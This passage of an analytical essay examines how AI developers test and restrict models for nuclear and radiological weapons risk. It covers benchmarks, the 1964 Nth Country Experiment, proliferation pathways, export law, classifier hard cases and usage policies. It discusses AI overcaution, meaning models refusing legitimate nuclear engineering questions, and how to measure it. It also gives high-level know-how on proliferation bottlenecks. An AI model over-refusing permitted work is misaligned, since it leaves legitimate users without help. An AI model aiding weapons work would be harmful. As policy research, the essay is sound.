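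The reasoning is honest, and a company that published a confident nuclear risk level based on 309 multiple-choice questions would deserve less trust than one that admitted it could not set one. Still, it is odd that the difficulty of measuring a risk became a reason to report on it less. That reason is also weaker for radiological weapons, where secrecy about weapon design matters much less. OpenAI expects nuclear weapons to be the more severe danger and focused its research on them.

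The new category covers a model whose help could determine whether someone succeeds in creating a radiological threat, or that could enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Read literally, that phrase might exclude help to a government whose weapons programme is already public knowledge. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with "appropriate US government actors".

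OpenAI applied the change that month, when it released o3 and o4-mini and judged them against the three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI returned to nuclear risk in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together and sorts models into three tiers by how much help they could give. Tier 2 is for models that let novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the examples for Tier 3 are biological, so a model that was very useful to a nuclear weapons project would have no obvious place. OpenAI repeats that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and says it will keep working on the subject and talking to national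 security officials.

When OpenAI announced the document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI does not appear to have put nuclear risk back on the tracked list. The safety overview at the start of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses at length cyber attacks, the first risk for which an OpenAI model has reached the top threshold, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

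### "CBRN" tests without nuclear questions

Other developers' reports often have "nuclear" in a heading but contain little about it. Amazon's safety framework has a category for CBRN weapons proliferation, and the company has promised to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Amazon did so in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), but the question sets it describes under the CBRN heading are about biology and chemistry. The listed topic closest to nuclear risk is "radiochemical separations."

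Six months later, Amazon described the same questions without that phrase in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71 percent on the chemistry set, compared with 66 percent for Nova Premier. Amazon also used independent studies of human uplift. None of the automated tests described in the paper would have shown whether the model could help with a nuclear weapon.

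The questions in both reports come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a standard public set that any developer can run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the set, which covers biology, chemistry and computer security but has no nuclear section. More than half of the 3,668 questions in the version that developers commonly cite are about computer security.

The benchmark's creators wanted to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any, so they wrote questions about the "precursors, neighbors, and components" of dangerous information and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. This method may explain the gap, because a nuclear question hard enough to be informative is more likely to involve legally restricted information. They could probably have written easier questions, but developers can already use university exams to test that level of knowledge.

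The benchmark has nevertheless become a routine part of safety reports. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's model scored 78 percent on biology and 65 percent on chemistry, somewhat below the other open-weight models in the comparison. The report cites these scores as evidence that the model adds no new danger. That is reasonable for biology and chemistry, but developers have no comparable public score for nuclear weapons.

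### Nuclear benchmarks with other purposes

Researchers have written public tests on nuclear subjects, but mostly to check whether models are good enough for legitimate work. An early one, *NuclearQA* (2023), had experts grade free-form answers from 1 to 5. A fully correct answer got 5, a partly correct one 4, a wrong answer on the right topic 3, and nonsense 1. This takes much more of an expert's time than multiple choice, but it distinguishes nearly correct answers from nonsense.

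*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, tests models on about 1,240 nuclear engineering questions. The researchers took a cheaper approach by using AI models to help write and grade the questions. Each answer is a yes or no, a number, or a short text. Models generally did well on facts and considerably worse on calculation and on understanding concepts.

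This pattern also matters for safety testing. Engineering a device depends heavily on calculation, so a test made up of factual questions would make a model look more capable than it is. But Yuchi and colleagues wanted to know whether engineers can rely on these models, so for them a high score is a good result. Neither benchmark was designed to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

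The word "proliferation" in a benchmark's description can also mislead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation. The choices varied between models, and in escalation scenarios the readiness to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which country the model was advising. These results should matter to a government that lets a chatbot draft options for a crisis, but they have no bearing on whether the chatbot could help build a nuclear weapon.

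### What a multiple-choice score can show

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. Amazon's test questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71 percent in chemistry, which gives a *k* of about 61 percent. Models can often rule out one or two options, which makes the share of answers they know even lower.

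Scores on small sets also vary more by chance than scores on large ones. A score of 74 percent on 87 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about nine points either way. On the set of 222 questions, deep research beat o1 by 3 points, or about seven questions, which could easily be luck.

A more basic limit, even for a perfect score, is that a model only has to recognise the right option, while someone with a real project has to know what to ask, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to do next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that, in chemistry, higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate a weapons capability, and that the test does not show whether a model could use its knowledge in a task with many steps. The test also does not show whether the model would help, because Beam's developers used a method in which the model writes nothing and so has no chance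 to refuse. A program reads the probability the model gives each option and counts the highest as its answer.

In nuclear engineering, textbook knowledge is an especially poor measure of weapons skill, since thousands of students learn reactor physics every year and very few of them could build a weapon. Low scores are more informative, because a model that can't do undergraduate reactor physics, even with its safeguards removed and with good prompting, is unlikely to be much help with weapon design. OpenAI likewise writes in its 2026 framework that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has it.

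These tests become less useful as models' scores rise. Deep research got 90 percent on the benchmark's biology questions in early 2025, compared with 86 percent for o1 and o3-mini. Near the top of the scale, the remaining differences may come from badly written questions. OpenAI has not published its latest models' scores on Hecla's questions, but those scores would very likely be well above 77 percent.

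None of these scores measures uplift. OpenAI uses the word for results such as GPT-4.5's 9-point lead over the older GPT-4o on the 87 harder questions, but there it means only that one model scored higher than another.

### How to build a better one

The easiest improvement would be to have the models write their answers. OpenAI did this in biology by turning 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures into short-answer ones, and had 19 scientists take the same test for comparison. In a nuclear version, models could give numbers and explain what went wrong in a civilian experiment, and nuclear engineers could grade the answers on something like the five-point scale. The developer should publish separate scores for nuclear and radiological questions, and decide in advance at what score it would act.

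A developer could also measure uplift on a harmless task that needs similar skills. For example, it could give sixty physics graduates a week to diagnose faults in a simulated research reactor, half with the model and half with only books and a search engine. If the model made no difference, the result would be mildly reassuring. If it made a large difference, nobody would know how much of the benefit carried over to weapons, but the developer would have a much better reason to ask the government to examine the model more closely than a high examination score would provide.

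Nobody outside the government knows whether a model's score on unclassified questions predicts its score on classified ones. The most useful step would be for the NNSA to compare the two, for example by testing eight models on both sets of questions and ranking them on each. If the rankings were nearly the same, developers could use the unclassified test on every new version and reserve the classified test for models that did unusually well. If the rankings were very different, developers would know to stop relying on the unclassified test. The agency could tell developers whether the rankings matched without revealing any questions, answers or classified scores. However, eight models is a small sample, and the relationship might not hold for the next generation.

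## Whether a model trained on public data can help build a bomb

A high score on nuclear questions matters only if someone could do something with the knowledge. The case for testing models goes roughly like this:

1. Useful knowledge about making a nuclear weapon is scarce.
2. A capable model can find, assemble or work out some of it from public sources.
3. Some state or group wants a weapon and is stuck for lack of that knowledge.
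4. Access to the model therefore makes it more likely that someone new will get a nuclear weapon.

Anthropic made a weaker claim in August 2025, when it wrote that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Someone who doubts half of the argument could still agree with that. Dirty bombs need a separate argument because they are much easier to make than nuclear weapons.

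### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence on how much public sources can help someone design a bomb is about sixty years old. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, the weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore, asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb from open literature. Four countries had tested one by then, and analysts called the question of which country would be next the "Nth country problem". The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

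The main record is the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released it with later records of the project. Energy Department reviewers removed the bibliography, most of the design and the major conclusions, so the public can read how the experiment worked but little of what the physicists wrote.

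David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. They could use published work and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. They still received Q clearances, because the law would treat whatever they designed as secret. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no weapons expert could give away an answer through a facial expression.

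Dobson and Pipkorn chose the harder of the two bomb designs the United States had used in 1945. They admitted that they could have finished the easier one much sooner, but thought the harder one had more potential and was a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

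The laboratory had expected the project to take a year. It took three years and about three person-years of work, ending with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies to brief officials, and learned whether the bomb would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that the weapon designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

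Zhang and Henderson recount that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, also designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and that the government classified his design. The Livermore design is stronger evidence because professional weapon designers supervised the project and judged the result.

The experiment is good evidence that capable people can work out a bomb design without seeing any secrets. A model with similar abilities might do the same. But the experiment also suggests that this knowledge was not very scarce even in 1967. A government that can hire three good physicists can get a basic design in a few years, and a chatbot would save it little more than the cost of hiring them.

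### What the physicists did not have to do

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden never made any plutonium or built any part of a bomb. The report assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. It estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. By comparison, designing the bomb took three person-years in total.

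The three physicists were also more able than most. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. This supports testing AI models, because a terrorist group would struggle to recruit three such people and keep them working in secret for three years, while anyone can open an account with an AI company.

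Frank also doubted that the secret of a bomb could fit on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding. The National Security Archive connects this to tacit knowledge. The three physicists needed some tacit knowledge to finish a design, and builders would have needed much more to turn that design into a weapon.

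The result applies only to a simple fission bomb. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that public literature is enough to design the more advanced weapons in today's arsenals.

### Whether a model can go beyond its training data

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA has nothing to protect. On this view, a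 reassuring result from the NNSA's own tests would also mean little, because it would only confirm that nobody had trained Claude on secrets.

Khlaaf made the criticism in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article by Gault (2025). Anthropic replied there that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks. That is a fair answer to the objection that today's Claude is harmless, but it doesn't fully answer Khlaaf, because her argument implies that a future model would be harmless too if it had also seen no secrets.

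Khlaaf is right that a model can't recite a classified document it has never seen, and it also can't deduce a number that someone had to measure. But the physicists Dobson and Selden got a working design without seeing classified information either. Information is secret because of its legal status, which has little to do with how hard it is to work out. Khlaaf's argument succeeds only if models can't do what Dobson and Selden did.

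The claim that a model trained on public data can only repeat what is already public has become hard to believe. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, already thought it was weakening, because models had begun to produce new proofs and reaction mechanisms. Much stronger evidence came in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July, describes how a Claude model working with one researcher took 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and two years of expert review had missed it. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, calls them the field's two big open problems. The models could not have copied these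 results from their training data, because nobody had known them.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to a model that makes mistakes, though, because the model can try a thousand proofs and a computer can easily reject the bad ones. A weapon designer may have to wait for an experiment to reveal a wrong assumption about how a material behaves under extreme conditions. Allison and Herzog answer that simulation can now replace more of these experiments, often with open-source or commercial software. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Department, Bajema and Zarka (2025) stress that designs that work in simulation often fail in practice, and that most would-be proliferators cannot get the data needed to train a good specialised model.

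The best version of Khlaaf's objection is therefore that models lack experimental data and feedback. This lack seriously limits how much they can help with advanced weapons and manufacturing. It matters less for a crude design, since Dobson and Selden got the physics right without feedback from bomb experiments.

Bajema and Zarka finished their study in September 2025 and thought their assessment could soon be outdated. They wrote that if general-purpose models came to match human knowledge in every field, AI might start to advance science by itself and reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Models have come much closer since then, but they still don't match human knowledge in every field.

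### Terrorist groups and stolen material

Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault that he wanted Anthropic to explain its risk model in more detail. He was right to ask, because a terrorist group and a small state would need different kinds of help, and a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other.

Most specialists think the obstacle for terrorists is getting the nuclear material. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that a group might be able to build a crude device from public information, which leaves access to plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the main bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) takes the same view and suggests that stress-testing or strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models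 can do.

These two documents are not independent, because both came out of 2025 workshops that the Forum funded. The Forum represents AI developers, who would prefer the conclusion that security at nuclear sites needs more attention than their models do. But the National Academies also considered material the biggest obstacle, in a study with no such connection.

Strong protection for nuclear material keeps the danger small, but a model's knowledge can still increase it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and a 10 percent chance of making a working bomb if it does. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the second figure to 30 percent, the overall chance triples to 3 in 10,000. Better protection is valuable however good the models get. If it cut the chance of getting the material to 1 in 10,000, the group's overall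 chance with the model would be 3 in 100,000, lower than its original chance without one.

A model might also affect an attacker's chance of getting the material. The experts at the workshops worried most about how quickly AI can draw conclusions from public information about nuclear sites, which used to be too much for most people to work through. Lackner and Kara expect this to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning, and note that attackers would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous sites. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search large collections of documents. A test consisting only of questions about weapon design would not detect this danger.

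After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden thought that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". AI can help with the technical skills, but much less with the resources.

### States that can make their own material

A government that can produce plutonium or enriched uranium does not have to steal it. Gault points out that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot, which shows that a determined state can manage without AI. AI could still have made a difference, because North Korea's programme was slow and expensive, and other countries knew about it long before the first test. A state that could do the same work faster, with fewer people and in smaller buildings, would be harder to stop.

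Lack of knowledge is not what keeps many states from building nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce nuclear material but have chosen not to build weapons. A better chatbot would give them little they don't already have. States that already have nuclear weapons would also gain little from a basic design, though they might use AI to improve their arsenals.

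This leaves governments that want a bomb and have some scientists, but not enough specialists. They need knowledge to get the material, because enriching uranium or producing plutonium is a difficult engineering project. A model could help them do the calculations, choose equipment and fix the many faults that delay a new plant. The need for material is therefore a good reason to worry less about a terrorist with a laptop, but a weaker reason to worry less about a country with uranium ore and an engineering school.

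Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Several feared that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier. A bomb needs far less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a power reactor, so a secret plant can be much smaller than a commercial one. The same experts stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons programme. The report collects informed opinions and describes no case in which AI has helped someone enrich uranium.

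Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists more systematically, though only 20 to 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions and most came from the United States and its allies. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" and offers the most to those who already have expertise and money. But Bajema and Zarka also expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs, and possibly more useful to countries that are starting out. These findings are consistent if AI most helps a government whose engineers are competent but have never made a weapon.

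Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. This argument is persuasive for amateurs, but less so for a good engineer who asks an advanced question just outside their own field, the kind of question that delays a small team.

Bajema and Zarka point out that a user without expertise may not notice when a chatbot's plausible answer is wrong. A weapons programme that trusted such an answer could lose a year, and the model would then have reduced the danger. It would be unwise to count on this, because newer models make fewer mistakes and a competent team would check the important answers.

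Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, they argue that models can put into words much of what people need to succeed at a technical project. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They are writing about biological weapons, which a few people might produce in a small laboratory. Written advice might also shorten an engineer's training in a nuclear programme, but it can't replace a plant with several hundred workers.

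### How much the risk could rise

Allison and Herzog use a mathematical model to explore how AI could help a state build a bomb in secret. They score proliferators' ability to hide a programme (*P*, which starts at 20) and other countries' ability to detect one (*D*, which starts at 50). The difference, *P* − *D*, shows who has the advantage at a given time. AI and other technologies such as 3D printing push *P* up quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling of 120. *P* has a ceiling because even perfect design advice cannot remove the limits on material and production. *D* rises in occasional jumps, since governments tend to improve detection after a crisis.

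Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes a secret attempt about once every twenty years. If the technology that helps proliferators doubles in capability every three years, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade, *R*, is 0.17. If it doubles every seven months, *R* is 0.40. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−*R*), or 16 percent in the slow case and 33 percent in the fast one. When they also assume that a large advantage leads more states to try, *R* in the fast case rises to 1.44 and the chance to 76 percent.

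These figures depend almost entirely on the assumptions. One attempt every twenty years is half an attempt per decade on average, and the model sets the chance of detection at 10 percent or more, so *R* could never exceed 0.45 without the extra temptation. A result of 0.40 means that detection has almost completely failed, which follows from how fast Allison and Herzog let *P* grow. They had no measurement of how much AI helps a weapons programme, and they describe the model as a way to structure the analysis, not as a prediction.

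The model is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. The jump from 0.40 to 1.44 comes entirely from more governments deciding to seek nuclear weapons. A large early investment in detection removes nearly all the risk in the slow case but hardly any in the fast one. Without the extra temptation, *R* in the fast case falls only to 0.39. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, controlling access to the technology or reducing governments' desire for nuclear weapons would do more good than better detection.

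Bajema and Zarka think much of the discussion of AI and weapons neglects intent. A model that makes a bomb easier to build adds no danger until someone decides to build one, and they note that most terrorists, and many states, stick to methods they already know. But intent can depend on how hard a bomb is to build. A government may decide against building one because it expects to fail or be caught, then change its mind when its scientists report that the project now looks manageable.

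The case for testing is therefore strongest when the potential user is a government with capable engineers, little weapons experience and a reason to hide its work. Nobody has shown publicly that a model has given such a government significant help, and specialists are still working out what to study. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, RAND, 2026) calls for "a robust research agenda" on AI and these weapons. But testing a model requires less proof than banning it, because testing costs little compared with the harm a single new nuclear programme could do. Testers should spend at least as much effort on production and engineering as on the basic design of a bomb, which three young physicists worked out in the 1960s.

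## Telling weapons-related from civilian nuclear questions

A government trying to build a bomb in secret would need help producing the nuclear material, and the civilian nuclear industry works on many of the same problems. An AI company that wants its model to help the industry but not the secret programme has to tell them apart, usually only from what the user types.

### What reactors and weapons share

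Reactors and bombs split the same kinds of atoms. A reactor has to keep the chain reaction steady, but reactor designers and bomb designers need the same measurements of how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium.

Civilian and weapons programs also use some of the same materials and equipment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, and ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, that plutonium is why one of the main US export rules covers commercial reactors. Non-nuclear industries also buy some of the equipment, such as vacuum pumps and precision machine tools.

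The questions that are difficult to classify are mostly about producing and handling nuclear material, which both power stations and weapons require. Other subjects overlap less. Power stations have no use for a chain reaction that is over in an instant, and knowing how to maintain a turbine is little help in building a bomb.

### Where the law draws lines

The best-known threshold is 20 percent uranium-235, the level from which uranium counts as "highly enriched" by international convention. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. The threshold works well for material because an inspector can measure a sample, but it is a poor guide to which knowledge is sensitive, because enriching uranium to 5 percent takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90 percent. A filter that flagged every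 mention of uranium enriched above 20 percent would catch journalists writing about Iran and historians of the US Navy, whose reactors run on highly enriched uranium, but would miss someone asking how to run a plant that enriches uranium to 5 percent.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has nearly fifty member governments, keeps two control lists of goods and related technology. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, and the other covers industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Members agree to require export licences for both. A licensing official knows who is buying, how many they want and where the goods will go, and can refuse a suspicious order. A chatbot has only the user's mention of a pump to go on, and many people mention pumps. A user can also ask about the task a machine performs without naming the machine.

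The Energy Department's rule on assisting foreign nuclear work, 10 CFR Part 810, comes closest to a rule for conversations because it covers what one person tells another. It applies to technology and help for producing special nuclear material abroad, including reactor technology. Telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in the United States. The permission required often depends on the recipient's country. An American company can share reactor designs with a French firm under a standing permission, but it generally needs specific permission for a country that is not on the approved list. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list, and Thailand joined in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Help with enrichment or with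 reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, needs specific permission for every country.

Part 810 exempts public information, but the Department of Energy warns that "interpretation or analysis" of public information may fall under the rule if the analysis itself is not public. A chatbot's answers could reasonably be described this way, even if the model learned only from public text. If the exemption covered such answers, a model could explain nearly anything it could work out. Otherwise, an AI company might need the Secretary of Energy's permission before its model helped an Indian student with a reactor design.

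The rule also depends on facts that do not appear in a chat, such as the user's citizenship and the terms for publishing the work. A university's reactor modelling is exempt if the university will publish all the results, but not if a corporate sponsor can first remove its trade secrets, even if the calculations are identical. The process is also slow. The department normally takes up to 30 days to advise whether an activity qualifies for a standing permission, and small businesses told it that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help.

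To decide whether information about enrichment or reprocessing counts as especially sensitive, department officials consider what the receiving country already knows and what facilities it has. This practice would be worth copying because it is close to asking about uplift, but it requires knowing who the recipient is.

### Six hard cases

Without that knowledge, a model or a human reviewer has to rely on signals in the conversation, such as how specific the questions are, their order, the purpose the user gives, and whether the user wants help hiding something.

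A student might ask how centrifuges enrich uranium and why a plant needs so many of them, which any good textbook explains. Specificity is the most useful signal for telling such questions from weapons-related ones, because courses teach principles, whereas someone with a real plant has trouble with a particular machine. Exact numbers are a weak sign, since homework is full of them. A question about why equipment in use keeps failing is a better warning, though employees of legal enrichment companies ask that too. General questions aren't always innocent either, since an engineer newly assigned to a secret programme might well start with the textbook.

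The specificity of a question hardly helps a reviewer judge whether it comes from a reactor engineer working on criticality safety, which means preventing accidental chain reactions in stored or processed nuclear material. The work consists of detailed calculations about amounts and arrangements, and the same calculations show roughly where safety ends. A reviewer can learn more from the order of the questions. A safety engineer usually returns to margins, containers and the licence, while someone with another aim would keep moving towards the conditions for a chain reaction. Even the order can mislead, because a careful engineer studies the accident itself to find out how close the material is to it.

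An AI company could check a hospital physicist's stated reason for asking about isotopes, at least if the hospital pays for the account, but anyone using a free chatbot can falsely claim to work at a hospital. Most of these questions have no bearing on nuclear explosives, and the main concern is theft of radioactive sources for a dirty bomb. Isotope production is an exception because, for decades, producers made the most widely used diagnostic isotope from highly enriched uranium. A question about where a hospital gets its isotopes can therefore lead to a discussion of weapons material. Part 810 exempts the production of medical isotopes only if the process does not involve special nuclear material.

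An honest purpose does not by itself make a question safe to answer. Historians of the Manhattan Project tend to ask why officials chose one method over another and who knew about it, and the answers are little use to someone building a weapon. But a technical detail written for a history book would be just as useful to a builder, because the physics has not changed since 1945. Howard Morland was writing a magazine article, and the government still sued *The Progressive* over it. The wording of a question can also mislead. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety test in English and Korean, includes requests for sensitive military and infrastructure information worded as plain factual queries, because a model may refuse to give instructions yet readily disclose operational details when asked this way.

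An arms-control analyst may want to estimate a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Analysts also routinely ask how a country might hide a plant, because otherwise they can't judge whether inspectors would find it. Elsewhere, such questions would be the most alarming signal. A request to help conceal the user's own purchases or building work is much more worrying, but a user can present their own project as somebody else's. Anthropic also found that its nuclear classifier had wrongly flagged conversations about news events in the Middle East, and that a later step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them.

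Fusion looks like the easiest case because most fusion researchers work on things like magnets and hot gases that have little to do with weapons. US regulators also seem fairly relaxed about it. Part 810 exempts fusion reactors "per se", and in February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed licensing fusion machines under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover radioactive material in medicine and industry. However, thermonuclear weapons use fusion too, and Lawrence Livermore compresses tiny fuel pellets with lasers partly to study conditions inside weapons. Fusion machines also give off neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. This may be why the exemption includes the words "per se". A reviewer would do best to watch for a user moving from questions about running the machine to questions about making material with it, although researchers who study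 how to prevent that would do the same.

### How AI companies word the ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed wording on nuclear weapons of any large American developer's policy. It prohibits designing or producing them, including work on "weapons-critical technology" such as "fissile material production, enrichment, or device design". An earlier version, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, banned developing nuclear weapons "or their precursors" without mentioning enrichment. The new wording is more specific, but it doesn't make clear whether a legal fuel company may use Claude to improve its enrichment plant. The company probably may, because the sentence is about weapons and Anthropic says elsewhere in the policy that it does not rule out any particular industry, though a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

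OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", including nuclear and radiological weapons. They list no specific nuclear subjects, so whether a question is allowed depends on its purpose. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention nuclear weapons. It prohibits helping with violence, terrorism and illegal activities, and allows exceptions for educational and scientific reasons. Google's separate *Policy guidelines* for the Gemini app rule out "guides for building weapons".

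Meta's ban is much broader. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "nuclear industries or applications", listed between warfare and espionage, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the phrase. Read literally, this stops a power station from using Llama to summarise a maintenance manual. Meta may have meant only dangerous uses, because the list comes under a heading about activities that risk death or injury. Either way, the broadest ban is also the hardest to enforce, because Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama. It might deter a utility with a legal department from legitimate uses, but it wouldn't deter a bomb-maker.

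A usage policy governs what customers may do, not what the model will answer. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. Customers can apply for adjusted access for some work that Anthropic's safeguards restrict. The company gives its cybersecurity and life sciences programmes as examples but doesn't mention one for nuclear engineers. OpenAI lets users appeal against its decisions and grants some partners exceptions case by case.

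### Whether models refuse legitimate nuclear work

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often models refuse legitimate nuclear questions. Indirect evidence suggests that refusals are not a large problem for routine work.

In May 2025, fourteen teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent a day using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on real research problems. Six teams worked on fusion and eight on fission, with projects that included reactor corrosion, medical isotopes and raising a reactor's power. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* that the models produced faulty code, incorrect values and bad citations, and could not write working inputs for restricted simulation software. Their list of problems does not include refusals. The scientists also complained of "overly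 general responses", which could be either indirect refusals or the result of gaps in the models' training. The test lasted only a day, used models that are now old, and took place before Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier.

Exam scores support the same conclusion. In the Los Alamos benchmark, Yuchi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered about 80 percent of the true-or-false questions correctly. If they counted refusals as wrong answers, the model refused at most about a fifth of the questions. But these questions mostly test basic facts, and a model could answer all of them and still refuse questions about enrichment.

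A better test would pair harmful and innocent requests on the subjects where they are hardest to tell apart. *ROK-FORTRESS* has a suitable design. It pairs each of 1,235 harmful requests, on subjects that include nuclear and radiological threats, with an innocent request that uses similar keywords. A model that refuses both requests in a pair is reacting to the keywords, and one that answers both has failed to detect the harmful request. Nuclear engineers could write such pairs for criticality safety or isotope production, and developers could publish how often their models make each error without revealing anything sensitive.

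### Weighing a wrong refusal against a miss

Wrongly refusing civilian nuclear questions will do more harm as the industry uses AI more. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes the industry's adoption of language models as still limited. That may change soon. In July 2026 the Energy Department selected Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, for $60 million over three years (World Nuclear News, *Prometheus project selected for federal support*, 2026). Its 32 partners want to use AI to design, license, build and run reactors, and to halve the reactors' deployment time and operating costs. A model that refused questions about fuel fabrication or criticality would be of little use to them. Some critics would consider the lost help less valuable. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, warn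 of oversimplification and other risks when people use generative AI for nuclear licensing.

Answering a weapons-related question by mistake could contribute to a nuclear weapon, but the expected harm depends on how much the particular answer helps, so doubt alone doesn't always justify refusing. If refusing a legitimate user does harm *R*, answering a weapons-builder does expected harm *M*, and the chance that the user is a weapons-builder is *p*, then refusing is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *M*).

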